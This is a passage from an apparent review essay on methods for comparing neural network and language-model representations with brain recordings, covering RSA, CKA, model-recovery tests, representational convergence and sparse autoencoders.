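The choices alone can't determine these dimensions, because the choices depend on dot products between vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together. The method therefore requires every value to be zero or positive and favours vectors in which most values are zero. A rotation usually violates these conditions, so individual dimensions become comparable. For example, one dimension may have high values for animals and another for round things.

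The overall correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55. A few pairs of dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but the rest matched progressively worse. Mahner and colleagues needed 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the match, so the overall match didn't come only from the best pairs.

Even dimensions that seemed to correspond differed in content. Some pictures of animals scored very low on the network's animal dimension, while some pictures of cages and mesh scored high. People's dimensions mostly concerned what objects are, while more of the network's concerned how objects look. As a result, people and the network often made the same choice for different reasons.

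Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied a similar method to language models. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 to pick the odd one out of three objects about 4.7 million times each, giving ChatGPT-3.5 descriptions of the objects and Gemini pictures. They derived 66 dimensions from each model's choices and compared them with 66 dimensions from human choices. This part of the study uses only behavioural data for both people and models.

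For ChatGPT-3.5, 31 of the 66 dimensions correlated with a human dimension at more than 0.4, and for Gemini, 42 did. This threshold is lenient, because two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. The models also divided objects differently from humans. ChatGPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks, but none for colours such as red. Gemini had a dimension for insects that combined the human dimensions for animals and for disgusting things.

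Dimensions derived from a model's answers may not be features of its activations. Du and colleagues couldn't check this for ChatGPT-3.5 or Gemini, whose activations are private, but they compared answers with activations in two open models. Similarities derived from answers correlated with those derived from activations at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's answers also matched human similarity judgements much better than its activations did (0.70 against 0.42). The activations came only from the last layer, and in Qwen2-VL only from the part that processes images, so other layers might agree better with the answers. Still, a model can give human-like answers even if a given layer doesn't have a human-like geometry.

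The neural part of the study used the same collection of fMRI recordings as Doerig and colleagues. Du and colleagues estimated each dimension's value for the photographs and compared the results with brain activity, using the dimensions from human choices as a benchmark. With RSA, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones and Gemini's about 85% as well. With an encoding model, these figures rose to 90% and nearly 100%. We would expect such a rise if the models' dimensions contain much of the right information but in the wrong proportions.

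### Whether a shared geometry means shared features

If a model and a brain region had the same features at similar strengths, their geometries would match. A match is therefore some evidence for shared features, but it is weak evidence, because any two systems that place similar things close together will have somewhat similar geometries. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* found that, among 162 vision models, those that shared more dimensions with other models also better predicted activity in a monkey's visual cortex (r = 0.74). The proposed explanation is that these common dimensions reflect the visual world itself. If so, very different systems can match just because they learned about the same world.

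Because RSA and CKA ignore rotations, even a perfect match would not identify the individual features. The methods of Mahner and Du can distinguish rotated sets of features, but only by assuming that the dimensions are never negative and mostly zero. If a system's real features don't meet these conditions, the methods will still produce dimensions. Those dimensions may be easy to name but differ from the system's real features.

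None of these studies has paired a language model's dimensions with dimensions derived from brain activity. Du and colleagues came close by deriving dimensions from both models and brain areas, but they used these dimensions only to calculate distances, which they compared using RSA. Pairing the dimensions themselves would have been a more direct test.

A poor match wouldn't show that the features differ, either, since the model may have the brain's features at different strengths or have many additional features. Shared geometry is neither necessary nor sufficient for shared features. The matches in these studies are better evidence that models contain information about many of the distinctions the brain makes. The RSA results are also evidence that some distinctions prominent in the brain are prominent in the model.

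## Whether the scores can pick out the right model when the answer is known

Researchers can't check directly whether the model that best predicts a brain region is also the most brain-like of those compared, because nobody knows which features the region really has. They can test the scoring method, though, by using a known network in place of the brain. In this model-recovery test, they treat the network's activations or answers as if they were brain recordings, score several candidate models against them, and see whether the right candidate comes first. If it often loses, then coming first on real brain data is weak evidence that a model is brain-like. Nearly all the tests so far have used vision models, not language models.

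### Networks in place of a monkey's brain

In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) began by scoring 15 image-recognition networks on recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Some were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and others were transformers. Yet in three of the four brain areas the scores varied little, with a standard deviation below 0.03. Either very different designs are about equally good models of the cortex, or the score doesn't capture the differences between them.

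To find out, they replaced the recordings with activations from six known networks: three convolutional ones (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent network CORnet-S, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer. Each network in turn was the target, and they compared how well candidates of all six designs predicted its activations. The candidate that shared the target's design had usually been trained on the same images but from different random starting weights. For the MLP-Mixer, the candidate and the target were the same network.

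The conditions were deliberately easy. The activations contained no noise, the right design was always among the candidates, and each target layer supplied 3,000 units. Han and colleagues estimate that a sample equivalent to electrode recordings from a brain would contain 1 to 200 units per layer, because electrodes reach so few neurons.

Ridge regression on 3,200 images of synthetic objects gave the right design the highest score for most layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For example, CORnet-S predicted some layers of one ResNet18 better than another ResNet18 did. CORnet-S has recurrent connections, which ResNet18 lacks, so a researcher who took the target for an unknown brain would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections. For other layers, the right design scored highest, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

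CKA ranked the right design first for every target, although some wrong designs scored nearly as high. The margins grew when Han and colleagues used all of a target's units instead of 3,000. CKA has done less well elsewhere. Klabunde and colleagues reviewed attempts to match corresponding layers in networks that differ only in their random starting weights, and found that no measure consistently did best.

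Identification also worked better for deep layers than for early ones, and better with realistic images than with textures and noise. The difference between image sets may be partly due to their size, since the texture and noise set had only 135 images while each of the others had about 3,000.

In real research no candidate model has exactly the brain's design, so Han and colleagues ran a second test in which no candidate had exactly the target's design. They scored 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers against three new targets to see whether models from the target's own family scored higher. The two families' scores overlapped heavily, and the difference between them was not significant for 10 target layers using regression and for 15 using CKA.

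In their most striking comparison, AlexNet predicted the monkeys' brain activity about as well as it predicted the activity of another AlexNet, or slightly better. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because some targets are harder to predict than others. But if a network with exactly the right design scores no higher than this, a better model of the brain may not score much higher than AlexNet does.

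These tests check whether brain scores can identify a model's architecture rather than its features. Two architectures may learn the same features from the same images, and then their scores should be tied. Two copies of one architecture may also learn partly different features. The errors therefore show that a brain score is poor evidence about architecture, but they are less direct evidence about how well it identifies features.

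### Twenty models and millions of simulated answers

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, made the test more realistic by adding human inconsistency. They used behaviour instead of brain recordings, drawing on 4.5 million of the odd-one-out choices that Mahner and colleagues also used. The candidates were 20 vision models, and the test had four steps.

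1. They fitted every model to the human choices. If X holds a model's final-layer activations for the images, a matrix W remixes its columns, and the similarities that decide the odd one out are the entries of S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ.
2. They adjusted the randomness of each model's answers until it matched people's. One person's choice agrees with the majority of other people's choices 67.8% of the time.
3. One of the fitted models then generated a set of synthetic answers.
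4. All 20 models, including the generator, started afresh. Each learned a new W from some of the answers and predicted answers about images it had not been fitted on. Recovery succeeded if the generator predicted best.

The study ran 600 simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes. Guessing would identify the model that generated the answers 5% of the time. The method identified it less than 20% of the time with a few thousand answers to learn from, and less than half the time with 100,000. The success rate levelled off below 80%, even with 4.2 million answers. Adding ten more candidate models lowered it to about 70%.

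Avitan and Golan also tested whether the winner at least resembled the generator, which is easier than matching it exactly. The two had the same broad type of training in 73.7% of simulations. They belonged to the same family, convolutional network or transformer, in 70.3%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

One model, a version of CLIP trained to match images with captions, repeatedly scored highest on answers that other models had generated. Four of the 20 models predicted their own answers so badly that, on average, more than one other model predicted them better.

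### How fitting the weights hides the differences

Models P and R from the earlier example show how this can happen. Both hold features a and b, but a is ten times as large in R. Without fitting, R's similarity judgments would depend almost entirely on a and would differ from P's. A suitable W can shrink a to its size in P, so that R gives exactly the same answers as P and the answers can't be used to tell the two models apart. Real models don't contain exactly the same information, but they share enough of it for fitting to remove much of what distinguishes them.

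Some models kept winning, but the winners would have been random if fitting had only produced ties. To explain why, Avitan and Golan measured how much fitting changed each model's distances between images. Generators whose distances changed a lot were harder to recover, and candidates whose distances changed a lot were worse at predicting other models' answers.

This probably happened because every generator had first learned to answer like people. A model whose distances already resembled people's, such as CLIP, had little left to learn from the synthetic answers. A generator that had needed large changes had to relearn them all from limited data. The penalty on W probably made this worse, because it discouraged changes to a model's distances. Generators whose fitted activations varied along many dimensions were also harder to recover. The number of weights doesn't seem to be the cause,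 since reducing every model to 500 principal components didn't help.

Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility in the fit, from no fitting, through rescaling each unit separately, to the full matrix W. As flexibility increased, the models predicted human choices better, but the test identified the model that had generated the data less often. With the full matrix, several models came close to the limit set by human inconsistency, and no model was significantly better than all the others.

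Fitting has a similar effect on simulated brain scans. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, built the responses of 121 artificial voxels from ten features, then compared the true model with a rival that had one of the ten replaced. This comparison is close to testing whether a model has the brain's features, because the rival lacks exactly one of the features that produced the responses.

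The true model and a rival lacking one of its ten features were tested by comparing similarities between stimuli, first without fitting any weights, then on held-out stimuli after fitting weights from features to voxels. At low noise, fitting raised the true model's correlation with the voxels from 0.37 to 0.62 and the rival's from 0.33 to 0.59, so the gap between them stayed at about 0.03. At higher noise, when neighbouring voxels shared some of the noise, fitting lowered the share of correct choices from 73% to 68%. The rival did well because it kept the other nine features, some of which were correlated with the missing one. The level of a score is therefore almost useless for deciding whether a model has one particular feature.

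Methods without fitted weights, such as RSA, aren't always better at picking out the right model. Gao and colleagues simulated a single response that was a weighted sum of features, and found that regression chose the true model 94% of the time, while two forms of RSA chose it 85% and 92% of the time. When the response depended nonlinearly on distances between stimuli, both forms of RSA chose the true model 99% of the time and regression 96%. Wu and colleagues found that RSA separates different designs of real vision models better than linear prediction does.

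Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* that a comparison can both predict well and identify the correct model. They propose allowing only the strictest set of transformations that can still map one animal's responses accurately onto another's. Under the same transformations, a model's responses must then map onto an animal's, and the animal's onto the model's, as well as two animals' responses map onto each other. This view is closer to Avitan and Golan's than it looks, because the conflict they measured between prediction and identification arises when researchers allow any linear transformation, and they also recommend using the differences between individuals to limit the fitting.

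These failures weaken the inference that the best-scoring model has the right features. They don't cast doubt on the claim that information is present, because a rival model that reproduces the generating model's outputs must contain most of the information behind them.

### Matching a region's relations to other regions

If models tie on one brain region, researchers can compare how well they match the others. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 image and video models with 19 regions of the visual cortex, using fMRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos.

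On the usual scores, several models with different designs, training data and purposes did as well as the best one in most brain regions, within the uncertainty from having only ten people. With linear prediction, the best models predicted one person's brain activity at least as well as another person's activity did. That left no room for improvement, so Höfling and colleagues relied mainly on RSA.

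To apply their new test to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, they compare V1 in one person with each of the 19 regions in another person, which gives 19 scores. They average these scores over many pairs of people to get V1's typical pattern. Then they replace the first person's V1 with the model layer that best matches V1 and compute the same 19 scores. The test result is the correlation between the model's scores and the typical pattern.

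A layer that resembled V1 should match other regions only about as well as V1 does. A layer with a broad mixture of features might match V1 equally well but would match later visual areas more closely than V1 does. The ordinary score for V1 can't distinguish these two layers.

The patterns were very consistent from person to person. For six regions, including V1, they also resembled the pattern of anatomical connections in 1,065 other people. No model reproduced a person's patterns as well as other people's brains did, and models with equal scores differed widely in how well they did so. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learned from video without labels, had the highest scores overall but did poorly on the patterns of most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to be among the best on both measures, most regions had few candidates left, and V-JEPA 2 was no longer a candidate for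 most of them.

Equal scores had therefore hidden real differences between the models. The patterns still don't identify features, because they consist of RSA scores, which rotations don't change. The models' failure may also be partly due to fMRI, which blurs activity across neighbouring areas and makes them look more alike in every human brain, whereas a model's layers have no such blur. In language research, the relational test that Jia included in L-PACT follows a similar idea.

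### What carries over to language

Nobody appears to have published a full recovery test for language, in which one language model generates artificial brain recordings with realistic noise and is then compared with several others on how well each predicts them. *ReSi* (2024) is similar in that its six tests are designed so that the right answer is known. It applies 24 similarity measures to language, vision and graph networks, but compares the networks only with each other.

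*Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (2021) estimated how well each of many sets of language vectors would predict brain recordings in each voxel, then tested whether each estimate matched its own set's actual results better than another set's. For some pairs of sets, such as those from neighbouring layers of a language model, the estimates matched the right set no better than chance.

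Ties are common with real recordings too. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters predicted readers' brain activity about as well as the versions with 7 and 14 billion. Only the version with 1.5 billion was clearly worse. Without a recovery test, we can't tell whether the three larger models share the features that matter for these readers or the score is unable to separate them.

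Recovery is probably harder in language. Han and colleagues had about 3,000 images, whereas Lepori and colleagues had 200 sentences and 2,304 numbers for each. The standard sentence sets used in *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) contain 243, 384 and 1,000 sentences. With so few sentences for so many numbers, the ranking depends heavily on the ridge penalty and on a few test sentences. Even in Gao and colleagues' simulations, where each model had only 20 features, reducing the stimuli from 200 to 100 lowered regression's success rate from 87% to 69% when voxels shared noise.

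The language models in these comparisons are also probably more alike than a convolutional network and a vision transformer, because most are transformers trained to predict words from similar kinds of text.

Language studies have other advantages. Some collect far more data per person. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024), for example, three people each listened to 20 hours of speech. A brain scan also provides thousands of measurements at a time, while an odd-one-out trial provides one choice among three. Having more measurements can help a great deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced one feature and simulated a single response to each of 200 stimuli, regression found the true model 69% to 76% of the time. When they simulated 121 voxels, it found the true model 92% of the time, despite more noise. However, each feature in that simulation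 had its own spatial pattern across the voxels. If voxels in the language network respond more alike than the simulated ones, the gain will be smaller.

Brain scores can probably distinguish very different models. Parra found a wide gap between models trained on text and models trained on protein sequences, although the difference in vocabulary alone might explain it. It is much less certain that the scores can distinguish two similar language models with different features. Avitan and Golan caution that their results don't show how severe the problem is for neural data.

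Researchers could use existing recordings to measure how well the scores pick out the right model. They would fit an encoding model for each language model, generate artificial recordings from one of them with as much noise as the real ones, and compare how well all the language models predict the artificial recordings. Avitan and Golan also recommend choosing stimuli on which the candidates disagree. For language, researchers would scan people while they read sentences for which two models predict different brain responses.

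## Whether the same outputs require the same internal features

A language model and a human listener process the same sentences, and both have to keep track of topics, word meanings and who did what to whom. Their activity could therefore correlate even if they do this in entirely different ways. The more ways there are to do it, the less a match reveals about the model's features. Any two systems that did it would have the same features if only one way existed, but if there are many, a match may mean only that both systems handle the same language.

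### One function, many hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the possible solutions for a very simple kind of network. It has two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output:

y = W₂h = W₂W₁x

Now take any invertible matrix Q, and replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The new network computes

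W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

so its output is the same for every input, including inputs it never saw in training. But its hidden activity has changed from h to Qh.

Suppose a network has to report whether a sentence is about a person and whether it is in the past tense. The input already gives both properties as ones and zeros, and W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, so the network simply copies its input. We then apply

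Q = [2 1; 1 1], with inverse Q⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows.

| Sentence | Input and output | Hidden activity before | Hidden activity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: about a person, present tense | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| B: not about a person, past tense | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| C: about a person, past tense | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |

The altered network's second layer recovers the first property as h₁ − h₂ and the second as 2h₂ − h₁. For sentence C, these are 3 − 2 = 1 and 4 − 3 = 1, as before.

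In the original network, A and B are the least similar pair, with a squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for each of the other pairs. In the altered network, A and B are the most similar pair, with a squared distance of 1, compared with 2 for A and C and 5 for B and C. RSA on these distances gives a correlation of −0.69, even though the two networks behave identically. An unpenalised regression would predict either network's hidden activity perfectly from the other's, because it can undo Q.

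Regression can fail too, because a hidden layer may carry information that the task doesn't need. The first layer can pass on irrelevant properties of the input as long as the second layer cancels them out, so the hidden activity can take almost any form. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues took a network that had to link items to their places in a hierarchy and found a solution in which the hidden activity for the items, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

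A representation is task-specific if the training data fully determine its geometry, and task-agnostic if its geometry depends on which of the possible weights the network has. For example, a network that solves the task with the smallest possible weights has task-specific representations. In the hierarchy task, such a network has similar hidden activity for items that are close together in the hierarchy.

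Braun and colleagues tested what this means for comparisons with brains by simulating networks that computed either the same function or different ones, then scoring how well each network's hidden activity predicted another's. Scores were slightly higher on average when the function was the same, but whether the networks' representations were task-agnostic or task-specific mattered more. Task-agnostic networks were the best predictors, even of networks with a different function, because their hidden layers carried extra information. Task-specific networks predicted task-agnostic ones poorly, even when both computed the same function. RSA scores involving task-agnostic networks varied unpredictably.

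Like the task-agnostic networks, a large language model carries far more information than a voxel's response reflects. When researchers use the model to predict that response, it can therefore do well without computing what that part of the brain computes.

Nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs from different hidden activity. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the network still gave each training image the same label as before. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a pattern, but the result shows that correct outputs alone don't determine the geometry of the hidden activity. If trained systems do end up with similar geometries, something else must be responsible.

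### Noise in the weights

One candidate is robustness to noise, but the kind of noise matters. If random noise of variance σ² is added to each input, the expected error grows by

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This depends only on the product W₂W₁, which Q leaves unchanged. The original and altered networks in the example are therefore equally robust to noisy inputs. Good performance on new data doesn't favour one over the other either.

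Noise in the weights has a different effect. The hidden activity multiplies any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error in W₁. If we scale the noise so that both count equally, the expected error rises with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the inputs. For the three sentences, this comes to 4 + 2 = 6 in the original network and 20 + 7 = 27 in the altered one. The lowest possible value for this task is about 5.5. Braun and colleagues proved that all the networks that reach the minimum have the same geometry, so robustness to noisy weights does force a task-specific representation.

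Synapse strengths, the brain's counterpart of weights, fluctuate, so the brain may well be under this pressure. Artificial networks are under similar pressure if their training includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of weight decay by training many linear networks to reproduce their inputs. Without it, none of the 48 pairs of networks compared at each training-set size came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA score. With it, nearly all pairs did once each network had about 4,000 training examples.

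The results fit the theory less well when the researchers trained image-recognition networks and compared a small linear part near the output. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed on distances. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, all 96 pairs also agreed on which images were nearest to each other without weight decay. Ordinary training may narrow down the solutions more than the linear theory implies.

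Even so, a language model and a brain need not have the same geometry. A task-specific representation depends on the task, and understanding speech involves much more than predicting the next word. Even for a single task, the solution with the smallest weights usually has a different geometry from the one most robust to noise in the weights. In both cases, the representation is fixed only up to a rotation. Two models that hold the same features rotated by 45 degrees, like the pair in the earlier example, are equally robust, so pressure toward robustness can't give two systems the same individual features.

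### Easy features take up more of the activity

Braun and colleagues' networks can compute the same function with many different internal geometries. A related problem arises within a single network, where two features can matter equally to the output but differ greatly in size.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network to report two features of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new lists. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%, according to their follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

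The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature before the easy one narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest of the gap arises because there are more ways to compute a hard feature. A simpler example is computing whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combine the results. The two methods produce different hidden activity, and a network may mix them, which spreads the feature over more dimensions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

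The network still made full use of the hard feature, even though it explained little of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues took the average difference in hidden activity between lists with and without the hard feature, then added a multiple of that difference to the hidden activity or subtracted it. This reversed the network's answer about the hard feature for every test list without changing any of its answers about the easy one. Reversing the hard answers also took a smaller change than reversing the easy ones. The share of variance a feature explains therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether the model uses it.

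The pattern also occurs in transformers, though its direction depends on the layer. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, the layer just before the output represented a noun's identity much more strongly than whether it was singular or plural. In the part of the network that reads the sentence, grammatical structure was the strongest feature. Features that are rare in the training data also tend to explain less variance. There are exceptions. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and certain training settings gave the hard feature a slight advantage.

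### How the imbalance distorts comparisons

If each feature in the first experiment lay along a single direction, the easy feature would have ten times the variance of the hard one. CKA squares variances, so the easy feature would count about a hundred times as much. Two networks that share an easy feature could then look almost identical by CKA even if they compute different hard features.

Using representational similarity analysis (RSA), Lampinen and colleagues found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look very similar to each other. When the researchers used several features at a time, networks trained on the same hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy features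 of the same inputs, so a researcher with only the RSA scores would have grouped the networks wrongly.

When regression is used to predict brain activity from a language model, the ridge penalty suppresses features that the model represents weakly, while features that the brain represents weakly make little difference to the score. For example, if a hard feature accounts for 5% of the explainable variance in a brain region, a model that lacks the feature entirely could still explain up to 95% of that variance, which most researchers would regard as an excellent result.

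Some researchers estimate the best possible score for a model by measuring how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. But if people compute the same hard feature in different ways, their brain activity won't predict that part of each other's, so a model could reach the estimated maximum without the feature. Lampinen and colleagues cite recordings by Tuckute and colleagues in which a few dimensions recur across people, but most of the explainable variance within each person lies outside those dimensions.

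Reducing activations to their largest principal components makes this problem worse, because it can discard features the network represents. In one of the networks from the 2024 experiments, the two largest components were enough to report the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. Several brain studies keep only the largest 50 components of a language model's activations. Those components may hold most of the information that predicts brain activity, but a feature's absence from them is very weak evidence that the model lacks it.

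### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, in which a system uses information that ordinary analyses wouldn't find. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to the same answer as the corresponding step on the original data.

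A toy version with whole numbers shows how this is possible. The key is a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, we add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. One encryption of 1 is 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714, and another is 1 + 4 + 5 × 101 = 510. To decrypt, we divide by 101, take the remainder, and check whether it is odd. The remainder is 7 for 714 and 5 for 510, so both decrypt to 1.

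Someone without the key can still compute with these numbers. Their product is 364,140, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 101. This is odd, so the product stands for 1, which is correct because 1 × 1 = 1. Their sum is 1,224, which leaves a remainder of 12. This is even, so the sum stands for 0, which is correct because the two original digits are the same. A computer can carry out any logical calculation with these two operations, though practical schemes use far larger numbers and keep the random part from growing too large.

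The size of an encrypted number depends almost entirely on the random multiple of 101, so a linear regression on such numbers would recover almost nothing about the digits they stand for. A model that worked this way would have a brain score close to zero even if it performed exactly the same steps as the brain.

Homomorphic encryption proves that systems can produce the same outputs with very different internal features, but there is no sign that language models or brains encrypt anything. It is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints push trained systems towards simpler formats. The example gives more reason to doubt that a low brain score proves a model differs from the brain than to distrust a high score.

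### The case for convergence

Trained networks nevertheless often resemble one another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) surveyed many examples and reported that, as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between things in increasingly similar ways. They propose that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they named after Plato's notion of an ideal reality behind appearances. On this hypothesis, images and text both reflect the same world, so a model that learns enough from either will arrive at much the same representation. If that is right, we might expect brains to arrive at a similar representation too.

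Their main evidence comes from 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. For each pair, they found the ten pictures that a vision model treats as most similar to its picture and the ten captions that a language model treats as most similar to its caption. They then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. This overlap grew as the language models became more capable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. The expected CKA between unrelated activations is roughly their effective number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. If each of two models varied along 300 dimensions, their CKA over 1,024 samples would be about 0.3 by chance. Deeper models also tend to score higher if researchers report the best-matching pair of layers, because there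 are more pairs to choose from. Neighbour overlap doesn't depend on model width in this way. If it is measured on each sample's 10 nearest neighbours among the other 1,023, the overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions about 200 times and counted only the part of each score above what shuffled pairs usually reached. The correction lowered the correlation between the language models' capability and their CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which things are similar to each other but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

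Shi, Han and colleagues think it is too early to abandon distances. When the correction is applied to the best pair of layers, its size depends on the layers with the most dimensions, which may not be the ones that match best. The correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models but barely changed it in the Pythia family. When they compared layers at a fixed depth, the trend in CKA kept its direction after the correction in all four families they tested.

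But the trends also depended on a minor step in preparing the data. For the BLOOMZ language models, CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with model size when the researchers first clipped extreme activation values, as Huh and colleagues had done, but fell without the clipping. This makes the trends hard to rely on.

The agreement is also modest, though above chance. Shi, Han and colleagues measured how many of a picture's ten nearest neighbours were the same in vision and language models, using sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures. The typical overlap fell from 9.1% in the smallest set to 0.85% in the largest. Part of the drop occurs because a picture's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a large set, so agreement requires finer distinctions. The overlap expected by chance also fell, from about 4% to 0.06%, so the measured overlap rose from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

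*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Among trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was highest on problems the models failed to solve. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics of the training data. Shared architecture can't explain why a vision model and a language model agree on which items are neighbours more often than chance. Shared data statistics could explain it, but this is close to what Huh and colleagues propose, since they expect the statistics of the world to drive convergence.

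*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that identifying what an internal structure represents requires analyzing how the system uses it in a task, and that similarity to another system's structure is not enough. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) regards the evidence for convergence between models as overwhelming, but says that even supporters of the convergence hypothesis haven't agreed on what models are converging towards.

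### Whether brains share what models share

If models and brains are approaching the same representation, whatever makes models more similar to each other should also make them more similar to the brain. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes testing whether factors such as model size, competence and training do both. Studies of size by Hong and colleagues and of training by AlKhamissi and colleagues only partly support the hypothesis, because brain scores stopped rising while the models kept improving at word prediction.

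A more direct test is whether the dimensions that models share are also the ones that match the brain. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs and training. The dimensions that recurred across networks matched human brain activity particularly well. The vision study mentioned earlier, which used recordings from monkeys, suggests the same.

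In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) selected sentences that different language models represent similarly and sentences that they represent differently, then compared the models with people's brain responses to both. The models matched brain responses better for the sentences they represent similarly, and the researchers found the same for images. They conclude that models match the brain because high-performing models and brains converge on the same representations.

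This is the best evidence so far that a brain match reflects more than the quirks of one model. Some drop in the average match is to be expected, though, because models that differ from each other can't all closely resemble the same brain. It is more informative to check whether any individual model still matches the brain well on the sentences where the models differ, because such a model might have features that the brain has and other models lack. The organisers of a debate at the 2025 Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, announced as a *Community Event*, treated it as an open question whether features that networks don't share are necessarily unlike the brain's.

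Lampinen and colleagues point out that models and brains may converge mainly on the easiest features, which dominate activity in each system whether or not they matter most to what it does. Such features would recur across models and predict brain activity well, just as the universal dimensions do. They also suggest an alternative, that learning, efficiency or the task itself leaves only a few workable representations. The available evidence can't yet distinguish between the two explanations.

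### When convergence makes a match informative

A model's match to brain activity is evidence that it has a particular feature only if a model without that feature would match noticeably less well. Convergence between models can help establish this, but only for features that every competent system needs. Suppose many language models with different designs and training texts all developed a feature for whether a sentence is about a person. Suppose also that removing this feature from the regression's inputs lowered every model's brain score, even after researchers controlled for sentence length, position and correlated words. It would then be reasonable to think that the brain represents the same distinction and that a new model with a similar score does too.

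In that case, we would learn rather little about the new model from the match, because we would already expect any competent model to have the feature. The match would be more informative if only some models of equal ability developed the feature, and only those matched the brain well. No study described so far has made that comparison for language.

Researchers would also need a score that depends on individual features. Neighbour overlap, CKA and the geometry that noisy weights favour don't change when the activations are rotated, so models could match perfectly on these measures and still divide the information among features differently. For language models, researchers would have to estimate the features first, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. But autoencoders are trained to reproduce the activations accurately, so they too may miss features that account for little of the variance.

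Convergence is least informative about features that only some models have. A model might have a feature for recognising that it is being tested. People listening to a story in a scanner don't need this feature, and a model can predict the story's next word without it. The pressures towards a common representation therefore give us no reason to expect the feature in the brain, and a high brain score would be equally likely whether or not the model had it.

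## Matching individual model features to brain responses

Rotating a model's activations doesn't change its ridge regression, CKA or RSA score, so comparing individual features requires estimating them first. Several groups have done this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They convert the activations into SAE entries, which people can often name, and fit the encoding model on those entries instead of the raw activations. This is the most direct test so far of whether a language model and a brain have the same features, but it depends on how well the entries capture the model's features and how finely the recordings resolve the brain's.

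### Why weights on raw activations are ambiguous

*Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) traces the problem to superposition. If a model has more features than dimensions, different feature combinations can give identical predictions. The weights are then non-identifiable, meaning no amount of data can show which combination a voxel responds to.

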